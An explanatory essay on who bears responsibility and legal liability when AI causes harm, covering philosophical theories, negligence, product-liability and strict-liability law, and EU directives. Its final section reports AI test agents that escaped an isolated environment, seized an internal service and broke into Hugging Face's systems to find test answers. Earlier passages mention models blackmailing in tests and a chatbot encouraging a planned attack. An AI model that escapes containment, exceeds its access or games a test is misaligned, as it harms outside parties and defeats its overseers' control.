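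This approach builds usefully on duties that people already recognise, but it is less convincing about how strong those duties are. Goetze makes their strength depend on how central the connection is to a person's identity, which is why a parent owes more for a child's behaviour than a citizen owes for a government's. By that measure, an engineer who lives for her work owes an injured patient more than a colleague who wrote half of the same code but works only for the salary. Being in a position to repair the system is a firmer basis for the duty, because it does not depend on how people feel about their jobs.

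### Too many people who must answer

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI leaves many people responsible, rather than creating a gap where nobody is. By responsibility he means answerability, a duty to give one's reasons to the people one has harmed. On his account, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that type. The lorry driver meets both conditions, although he did everything his duty required. He owes the child's parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. An answer need not be a technical explanation, so the developer of a model that nobody understands can answer too.

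Kiener starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's remark that a reason remains even when we fail to act on it. Someone who could not take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to say sorry. The driver had every reason not to hit anyone. Once he has hit a child, the next best thing is to face the parents, tell them what happened and assure them that he took care. Refusing would add an insult to their loss.

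Kiener offers this as the best explanation of our reactions, not as conclusive proof. Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and this driver has nothing to reconsider. One could also agree that the driver should speak to the parents but think ordinary decency requires it whether or not he is responsible.

With AI, many people meet Kiener's two conditions at once. In one of his examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do, and Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash. So must any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed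 to it. A smaller contribution may weaken the duty to answer but does not remove it. Carol would not have this duty if her only contribution had been a faulty backup system that never came into operation.

In practice, injured people cannot question everyone involved, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone can volunteer to answer, so that others can call on that person without injustice. A company could arrange this in advance by naming a senior manager whom injured patients may question.

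Kiener also suggests that if this practice worked well, we might not need blame unless the answers revealed a fault. That seems to expect too much of it. A patient disabled by a wrong dose may want an explanation but will also need money, and Kiener separates answerability from any duty to pay.

### A theorem about responsibility running out

Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death, not half responsible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, take the opposite view and derive an impossibility theorem from it. They require any legitimate way of assigning responsibility to follow four rules:

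1. Only those who causally contributed to an outcome receive a share of the responsibility.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew when they acted.
3. At least one share is large enough to matter.
4. The shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. For example, a doctor corrects a diagnostic model, which changes the model's next suggestion to the doctor. Each AI agent gets a score for autonomy, found by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Call the lowest score in the loop Λ. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee certain results of the loop with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the smallest such loop has *n* members,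 their shares can total at most

*n* · (1 − Λ)

The total responsibility that the participants can bear is less than 1 whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, and the rest then belongs to nobody. For one person and one AI agent, the threshold is 0.5. If the agent's two numbers are 0.8 and 0.7, Λ is 0.56, so the person and the agent can each bear at most 0.44, and 12% of the responsibility is left over.

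The proof also needs three assumptions about the group. Each AI agent's behaviour must be a mixture of what a person would want and a policy of its own. Members must be able to foresee an outcome to some degree if, and only if, they affect it. The loop must settle into a single stable state. The analysis also treats the network of who influences whom as fixed.

Loops between people and AI systems are common in real organisations, but the theorem's other conditions are more doubtful. Some agents hand work to new agents they create, so the network keeps changing. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons accountability fails. Runaway feedback, which automated trading may have produced in the Flash Crash, never settles, so the theorem does not cover some of the cases people worry about most.

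Nobody has measured whether any real organisation is above the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga checked their formula on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which shows only that the model is internally consistent. Their invented hospital scores 0.175 and their invented trading firm 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667 for a loop of three. Some responsibility is left over only if the trading agents become autonomous enough to push the firm's score past that threshold. At a score of 0.700, for example, 10% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

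A more basic problem is that the second rule is too strict even for ordinary accidents that involve no AI. A drunk driver may have only one chance in a thousand of hitting someone on the way home. If he does, he could bear no more than a thousandth of the responsibility under that rule, and there would be nobody to bear the rest.

The proof also seems to rely on a faulty inference, that members who have little information about an outcome must give it a low probability. A doctor who knows nothing about a patient can still be 99% sure that the patient does not have a particular rare disease.

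Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves say the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome. The theorem therefore gives more reason to reject dividing responsibility into individual shares than to conclude that nobody is responsible.

### Is it a problem if nobody deserves blame?

The philosopher Peter Königs argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps may exist but that we need not worry much about them. He says a gap arises only when nobody was careless or malicious. Developers still have a reason to try to prevent harm, because they are to blame if they are careless.

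Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), thinks it is contradictory to say that a responsibility gap exists but is not a problem. We cannot say that a calamity happened but bothered nobody, because a calamity is by definition bad. Likewise, if it is good to be able to hold people responsible, it must be bad to be unable to. Königs had anticipated this objection and wrote that if a gap has to be a problem by definition, he would say that there are no gaps.

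At that point the dispute is mainly about a word. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) more usefully defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories assign to people in a case and how much we firmly intuit that someone should bear. This leaves open whether we should revise the theory, the intuition or the way we build machines.

Champagne's stronger objection is that Königs asks engineers to foresee and limit risks that nobody can foresee. He compares an autonomous robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys who choose their own direction once fired. We could hardly blame a police officer for where such a bullet went, but we could blame the police chief who issued the gun. Champagne also has in mind a robot with something like free will, whose decisions have no causal link to its makers. Trained models are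 different, because a developer can measure how often they fail and change how they behave. Champagne himself advises putting pressure on companies before they release such machines, which is also when Königs wants engineers to take care.

### The wish to punish someone

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace part of this dispute to a disagreement older than AI over how much resentment and similar reactions matter to responsibility. People may still have these reactions even when an apology and full compensation have met every other need.

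In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) describes a gap that arises when people want retribution but nobody deserves it. He thinks this gap is much harder to fill than the gaps others had discussed. A company can pay for harm that was not its fault, but punishing it for that harm would be unfair.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. People in a nearby city later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in part as retaliation, although the vans belonged to a different company.

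People may also take out their anger on a person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the machine and its makers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot switched off, leaving two co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the wings lost their lift. At times the stall warning stopped because the measured speed was too low for the computer to accept, then sounded again when he correctly lowered the nose.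 Many news reports blamed pilot error. The pilots did make serious mistakes, but Elish argues that automation had taken away much of their practice and then returned control to them at an especially bad time.

After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly at fault. But Uber's software was not designed to expect people to cross outside marked crossings, and the company had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A pharmacist who has to approve hundreds of the prescription system's readings a day could end up in a similar position, having signed off on an error that she had a few seconds to catch.

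Danaher later came to see some responsibility gaps as an advantage. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher 2022) starts from choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss. Suppose two patients need the last bed in intensive care and have equally good claims to it. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years. People cope with such a choice by persuading themselves that it was easy, by passing it to someone else, or by making it and living with the guilt. If a machine chose, nobody would have to carry that burden.

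This benefits the doctor, and it would be cruel to look for a culprit when either choice was defensible. But somebody at the hospital still has to decide what the machine should take into account, and can answer for that decision to the family of the patient who did not get the bed. Outsiders may also find it hard to tell a tragic choice from a mistake by the machine. A hospital that welcomes the gap in responsibility after a tragic choice could easily use it to avoid questions about a mistake.

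### Holding the AI system responsible

If no person deserves punishment, one option is to punish the machine instead. Goetze compares this to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped after bad weather. Blame is supposed to make wrongdoers recognise what they did, and Goetze does not think current systems can do so. Thomas Hellström has suggested that systems trained with rewards and penalties respond to something like praise and blame, but Goetze answers that this is more like retraining a dangerous dog than holding someone responsible. "We cannot put an algorithm to jail," said an engineering manager, one of 27 AI professionals whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed.

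Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, wherever doing so solves a problem. Their paper, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, sets aside the question of what AI systems deserve. Under this approach, an AI agent could be subject to sanctions without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

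Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it does some harm, and there is no owner to pursue. Maritime law has long dealt with absent owners by letting courts arrest the ship and sell it to pay claims. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money, stop its software or cancel a registration it needs in order to trade. This would take a dangerous agent out of use. The threat might also deter agents that have property to lose, and sanctions might partly satisfy victims who want to see justice done.

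Arresting a ship works because ships are expensive and hard to replace, but an agent could copy itself and start again under a new name, much as the owners of a bankrupt company sometimes open another to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues recognise this and propose identities that agents cannot transfer, with a permanent record of which agent created which. Their proposal depends on a registry that agents and their owners could not easily evade.

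The more serious objection is that holding a machine responsible could shield the company behind it. Leibo and colleagues draw on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner gave a slave to do business with, which also limited how much the owner could lose. They suggest that AI agents could likewise be required to hold registered capital or insurance. If an agent with a fund of $1 million does $10 million of damage and the owner's liability stops at the fund, the victims bear the other $9 million. A company could run each risky agent with as little capital as the rules allowed and keep the profits.

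Leibo and colleagues want courts to pursue an owner when they can find one, and to treat the agent as the defendant mainly when they cannot. But this could give owners a reason to make themselves hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent had an owner, but for more than a week nobody could identify them. A law could require agents to hold money to compensate their victims without limiting what the owner owes, just as someone who has a court seize a ship over a claim can often still sue the shipowner.

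## How does the law assign liability when nobody can explain the cause?

Suppose a prescription system reads 5 mg as 50 mg, and a patient gets ten times the right dose. The patient will probably need money and may have to sue for it. No witness will be able to explain why the model made the error, but the court still has to decide the case. How much it needs to know depends on the type of claim. A prosecutor usually has to prove what was in the defendant's mind, while someone injured by an escaped tiger has to prove little more than who owned it.

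| Rule | What the prosecutor or injured person has to prove | Usual result if nobody can explain the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal intent or recklessness | The defendant meant to do harm, or knew of a risk and took it unreasonably | Acquittal |
| Negligence | The defendant took too little care, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm | The defendant wins |
| Product defect | The product was not safe enough, and this caused the harm | Uncertain |
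| Presumption of fault | Facts that make carelessness or a defect likely | The defendant loses |
| Strict liability | The defendant's animal or dangerous activity caused the harm | The defendant loses |

### Criminal intent

For most serious crimes, the prosecution has to prove a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. In the leading English case on recklessness, *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set light to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn itself out. It spread to the building and did about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because neither boy had realised that the fire might spread, even though any adult would have.

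AI developers can rarely claim that kind of ignorance, because they have publicly warned about the dangers of their own products. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant knew of a risk of this kind of harm and that taking the risk was unreasonable. The prescription system's developer would have a good argument that the risk was reasonable if pharmacists working alone made more mistakes.

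Prosecutors cannot charge an AI model with a crime, because the law does not regard it as having a mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill young man who told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied "That's very wise" and assured him that he could do it. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook says Buckingham Palace). The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he did it. In English law, a person who intentionally encourages someone else's crime can be guilty of it, even if they say only a few words, so a human friend who sent those messages would probably have been guilty.

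Krook expects harder cases as AI agents start to hire people. On a website called RentAHuman, one agent advertised for someone to bring its user a Pepsi at a club in Barcelona. Suppose an agent hires a courier to carry a box that turns out to hold stolen goods. If the courier did not know the goods were stolen and the user had asked for nothing illegal, nobody had a guilty mind. Krook would hold users and hired workers criminally liable without proof of intent where the risk was common knowledge, and would create similar offences for developers whose systems harm the public. This is easier to justify for a company, which would pay a fine, than for a courier, who might get a criminal record. Common knowledge is also hard to establish for a technology that changes every few months.

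### Negligence

Someone suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. The California Legislature's analysis of *AB 316*, a bill on AI liability, applies this test to developers and users whose oversight of a system falls below a reasonable standard. The harm must also be of a kind a reasonable person could have foreseen. *Holding AI Accountable* (Lior, 2024) treats foreseeability as central to this area of law and notes that AI companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision.

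In two lawsuits over the same fire, liability depended on what the defendant should have known. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. It drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and destroyed much of the wharf. The wharf's owners sued but lost on final appeal in 1961, because the trial judge had found that nobody could reasonably have known this oil would burn on water. The owners of two ships damaged in the fire sued separately, with different evidence, and won in 1966. The court decided that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small risk of fire, and that stopping the leak would have cost nothing. The wharf's owners had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable, since their own welders had started it.

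A defendant can be liable for harm even if nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while a boy was playing with it, and the explosion burned him badly. The boy won because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

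This rule helps people injured by AI. Because the prescription system's developer could foresee wrong doses, a court would not need to know which weights caused a particular wrong dose. The rule helps less when a general-purpose model causes a kind of harm nobody had considered.

### The Hand formula

Foreseeing a risk does not oblige anyone to remove it at any price. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore, and sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He reasoned that leaving out a precaution is careless if

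*B* < *P* · *L*

where *B* is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a $2 million precaution would prevent an accident that would cost $500 million. The developer has to take the precaution if *P*, the chance of the accident, is greater than 2/500, or 0.4%. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is $5 million, so skipping the precaution is careless. At 0.1%, the expected loss is only $500,000, and the developer may skip it. If the precaution would only halve the chance of an accident, the threshold doubles to 0.8%.

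If one expert puts the chance at 0.01% and another at 5%, the expected loss is $50,000 on the first estimate and $25 million on the second, so the formula gives no answer until the court chooses between them. The court could average the estimates instead, but the result would depend on the weight it gave each one. Equal weights give an average of about 2.5%, which would make the developer careless, while giving the higher estimate a weight of one in twenty gives about 0.26%, which would not. Hand himself wrote two years later that the cost of care was the only one of the three quantities anyone could ever estimate in numbers, and often not even that.

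The formula still works for cheap precautions. A $20,000 precaution that prevented the same accident would be worth taking if the chance of the accident were above 0.004%, so the two experts would agree on it. Keeping records of what a model did, or making sure the company can withdraw it quickly, may be precautions of this kind. The formula fails when the precaution is expensive and nobody knows the risk, as when a developer is deciding whether to delay a new model.

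### Who has a reason to find out?

A developer can learn more about the risk by testing, but Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that it has little reason to. Ordinary people cannot foresee what an AI system will do, because it makes mistakes that no person would. One image classifier seemed to recognise wolves but relied on snow in the background. When Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine, Claude stocked tungsten cubes. Only careful testing reveals such habits, and for most commercial systems only the developer has enough access to test thoroughly. But looking for dangers creates evidence that the developer knew about them, whereas without that evidence it can say that the harm was unforeseeable.

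Rane would therefore have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people and does not belong where mistakes could seriously hurt someone. A developer could rebut this presumption by publishing a full account of how its system behaves, having outsiders test it on realistic uses, and letting them check the data. The developer would need a new review before selling the system for another purpose. Rane's example is software built to help with bail decisions and later marketed for sentencing.

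The problem is real, but existing law handles it better than Rane suggests. In one of her examples, a self-driving car kills a red-haired pedestrian who was crossing the road away from a marked crossing, perhaps because its training data included no such person. The company could not defend itself by saying that it had not foreseen the red hair, just as the workmen in Edinburgh could not defend themselves by saying that they had not foreseen the explosion. Testing too little can also be negligent in itself, for example if a developer runs 1,000 tests when 30,000 are needed.

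The patient's harder task is to prove that more tests would have prevented this injury. Thirty thousand tests would probably have revealed some error, but not necessarily the one that hurt the patient, and the company might not have known how to correct it. A presumption would help the patient most on this point.

Rane also overstates some facts. She writes that the main developers publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong, but Anthropic published the results of its own blackmail tests. She says that a Florida jury in 2025 was unconvinced when Tesla blamed a driver for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software, but the jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla.

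### "The AI did it"

A company might argue that it is not liable because the machine acted on its own. Air Canada came close to this in 2024, when it suggested that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion and ordered it to pay about C$800. The tribunal did not have to find out why the chatbot had invented the policy, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate.

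In California, someone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue in court that it "autonomously caused the harm". This rule, enacted by AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 as § 1714.46 of the California Civil Code (2025).

Despite the ban, the California Civil Code still lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability, or argue that other people were at fault. Although a developer may no longer argue that its agent acted by itself, it can argue that no careful developer could have foreseen what the agent did. The foreseeability argument is the stronger of the two, and it is similar to Matthias's reason for thinking that nobody is to blame.

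### Defective products

In product cases, courts look more at the product than at the maker's conduct. William Greenman was using a home power tool when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is liable when its defective product injures someone, even if nobody can prove that the manufacturer was careless. Other American courts soon followed.

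That rule is easiest to apply to a manufacturing defect, where one item differs from the design, such as a cracked bottle. Copies of a trained model are identical, so people who sue over AI will nearly always have to argue that the design was defective. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* explains that in 1998 the American Law Institute, whose guidance judges often follow, adopted a test for design defects that is closer to negligence. The court weighs the product's risks against its usefulness, and the injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer.

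Even without understanding the mechanism, an expert could sometimes show that a developer had used an inferior method. Anthropic, for example, greatly reduced blackmail by its models in tests by changing the training examples, without fully understanding why this worked. But to produce similar evidence, the expert would have to train or test comparable models, and few injured people could pay for that.

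American courts have not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service subject to ordinary negligence law. Abraham and Sharkey think in *Untangling AI Liability* that it would be a mistake to choose one answer for every use of AI. They would apply negligence to some harms, product liability or strict liability to others, and new legislation to the rest.

The European Union has settled much of this with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces its 1985 product liability rules and expressly counts software as a product. The directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for national governments to put it into their own law. The original wording accidentally left out products that went on sale on 9 December itself, and a correction in May 2026 included them. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a large enough update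 to an AI system makes it a new product.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm." A preamble guides judges but does not bind them as the articles do. Even so, this passage almost directly answers Matthias's lift company, which said it could not have predicted what its software would learn.

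The preamble also contradicts Rane's expectation that developers could reduce their liability by publishing what they know. A manufacturer cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, because the test is how safe the public may expect the product to be. It is unclear how this test applies to the prescription system. An error rate of one wrong dose in 10,000 may be less safe than people are entitled to expect from a machine, or safer than they could expect from a pharmacist.

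The directive has large gaps. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss, so an applicant whose bank wrongly refuses a loan gets nothing. Only individuals can claim, so a company gets nothing if an AI agent damages its computers. Software that people develop and share free of charge outside any business is exempt. However, a company cannot use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person, which removes one of the barriers Nissenbaum complained about.

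Information does not count as a product either, which could make it unclear how the law applies to chatbots. An Austrian newspaper once mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so was injured. The EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. If a chatbot gave the same advice, the harm would come from information, but the chatbot itself would be software, which is a product, so courts will have to decide which matters more.

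### When the accident is the evidence

In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from the upper floor of a shop in Liverpool and injured a man in the street. He could not say what anyone in the shop had done wrong, and the trial judge dismissed his claim. The appeal court disagreed, because barrels do not normally roll out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Today it usually applies only if the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness and the defendant was in control of whatever caused it.

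Rane offers this as a model for AI because it helps the side that knows less. A developer that runs a model on its own computers is clearly in control of it. The other condition is harder to meet, because a trained model makes mistakes even when its developers have been careful, whereas people know from experience that barrels stay put if handled properly. One wrong dose is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, though a hundred wrong doses of the same drug would be much stronger evidence. Congress avoided this difficulty with boilers in 1838 by writing the inference of carelessness into the statute.

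The EU has done something similar for defects. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the European Union's directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective in any of these cases:

- the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence when the court orders it to
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
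- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola* (1944), a California waitress won her case after a bottle burst in her hand, although she could not show what the company had done wrong. A system that turns a clearly written 5 mg into 50 mg would probably count as an obvious malfunction too.

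A further presumption deals with products that are too complicated for ordinary proof. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a drug that damages a patient's kidneys, and some doctors would have made the same choice. If the patient gives the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose the evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, and to present it in an understandable form. The developer may have to compile new documents, and the court can restrict who sees its trade secrets. If the patient still faces "excessive difficulties", they need only show that a defect was likely, or that a defect was a likely cause of the injury. The court must then presume the defect or the causal link, whichever the patient could not prove.

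According to the European Union's preamble, a patient may have difficulty proving a case when proof would require explaining "the inner workings of an AI system." The patient does not have to explain why the system's characteristics make the case hard to prove.

The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, sometimes without understanding the mechanism. It might run the same case through the system a thousand times and get a safe answer every time, or produce records showing that a nurse typed in the wrong weight. If it has no such evidence and cannot explain its model, it will probably lose. The subpostmasters faced the opposite presumption, because they had to challenge a computer that the courts presumed to be working.

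The rule depends heavily on what "likely" means. The preamble distinguishes it from the high degree of probability that national courts often require, but gives no figure, and judges in different countries may apply different thresholds.

### Strict liability

For some dangers, defendants are liable however careful they were. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at a circus elephant on its way to the ring in London. The elephant went after the dog and knocked down a booth, injuring a woman inside. The judge accepted that this elephant was as tame as a cow, but the circus still had to pay because elephants belong to a dangerous species, and anyone who keeps such an animal is liable for the harm it does.

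A similar rule covers some activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a Lancashire mill owner had contractors build a reservoir. Water burst through forgotten mine shafts beneath it and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless or known about the shafts, but he was liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do harm if it escaped. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the American Law Institute's current guidance, the activity must carry a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

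In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate rule for AI agents if reasonable care cannot remove the danger to other people. That concern seems to support strict liability, the rule for explosives, but ordinary chatbots probably wouldn't qualify because they are in common use. Training or testing a frontier model is a stronger candidate because only a few companies do it, though a court would still need evidence that the risk is highly significant. Strict liability makes it unnecessary to explain the accident, but someone must first know enough about the activity to classify it as abnormally dangerous. Nobody had to explain why the elephant chased the dog, because people had long known that elephants can be dangerous.

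*Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, gives a moral argument for a wider rule. It argues that we fail other people when we leave the care of their safety to a machine that cannot perceive or respond as a person would, and that whoever makes that decision should pay for the harm even if the decision was reasonable. This fits the feeling that the careful developer still owes the 500 patients something. But if the developer pays for every error while pharmacists pay only for careless ones, the safer method could cost more, and pharmacies might avoid it.

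Strict liability spares the court from estimating *P* in Hand's formula, which is a great practical advantage when nobody knows the risk. The developer has to estimate it instead, because it will pay for any harm, and it is better placed than a judge to do so. This works only if the developer can pay. A company with $50 million in assets can lose no more than that in a $500 million accident, so a $2 million precaution is worth its while only if the chance of the accident is above 4%, when the proper threshold is 0.4%. Compulsory insurance could correct this, though the insurer would also have to price the unknown risk.

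### Risks that nobody could have known

Under the European Union's directive, the manufacturer of a defective product is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. It depends on the most advanced knowledge anyone could have obtained, not on what the company knew. A developer therefore cannot use the defence merely because it did not understand its own product, or if more tests would have revealed the fault.

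Knowing that a type of fault exists may also be enough to lose the defence. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people sued in England after catching hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood was infected, but for part of the period they had no test to show which bags were. The judge held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can detect it in a particular item. On this reasoning, a developer that has publicly warned that its models may deceive people could not use the defence when one does, even if no test would have caught it. A single English judge made the ruling under the 1985 rules, so courts in the EU need not follow it.

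Under the new directive, a manufacturer that still controls its product, such as a chatbot on its own servers, can also lose the defence if a defect becomes discoverable after the launch. National governments can abolish the defence for particular types of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. They can also keep existing exceptions if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. Finland and Luxembourg did not allow the defence at all under the old rules.

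Ignorance can also limit strict liability outside product law. For years a tannery near Cambridge spilled small amounts of solvent on its floor, and the solvent seeped into a water company's well. In 1993 the House of Lords decided that the tannery was not liable under *Rylands v Fletcher*, because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen the damage.

### The European law that never passed

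In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that product liability leaves out, but it later withdrew the proposal. cep's *AI Liability* explains that, unlike under product liability, the injured person would still have had to show that somebody was at fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have demanded evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault had caused the harm. The directive would not have covered systems that only gave a person information for making a decision, so it would have done little for a patient whose doctor followed bad advice from an AI.

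In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would probably drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among governments. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that US Vice President JD Vance had just criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but the proposal was already in difficulty. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) records that the withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025.

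The argument resumed a year later, after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, said several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law that left businesses without full protection from such experiments. Product liability does not fill those gaps, because it compensates only individuals and generally applies only once a product is on the market or in use.

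*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a debate that October, Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover development and testing. She said that when a phone charger explodes, "we never call it innovative", and the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that Europe already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, its main law on the safety of AI systems. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology at the European Commission, takes a similar view.

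The AI Act lets regulators fine a company, but it does not give injured people a right to compensation. It can help them indirectly, because a patient who shows that a system broke one of the Act's safety requirements can ask a court to presume that the product was defective. A business whose network was damaged by an AI agent cannot use that presumption and must prove under national law that somebody was careless.

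## Who answers when an AI agent does what its developer did not foresee?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its computer systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions and reached some internal datasets and several credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The company found no sign that the agent had tampered with the models it offers to the public. It had reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not know whose agent had done it.

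Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models could hack, and had deliberately left some safeguards off to measure their full ability. The models left the test environment, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

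Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. If Matthias is right about the responsibility gap, we should expect to find nobody to blame in a case like this.

### What OpenAI knew beforehand

The developers had not anticipated that the models would get out, according to the AFP article *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (eNCA, 2026). But OpenAI's later technical report records several warnings.

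| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training get onto the internet, and an internal team notices some of the forbidden access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert during a hacking test; staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shuts the service down |
| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
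| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity with Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

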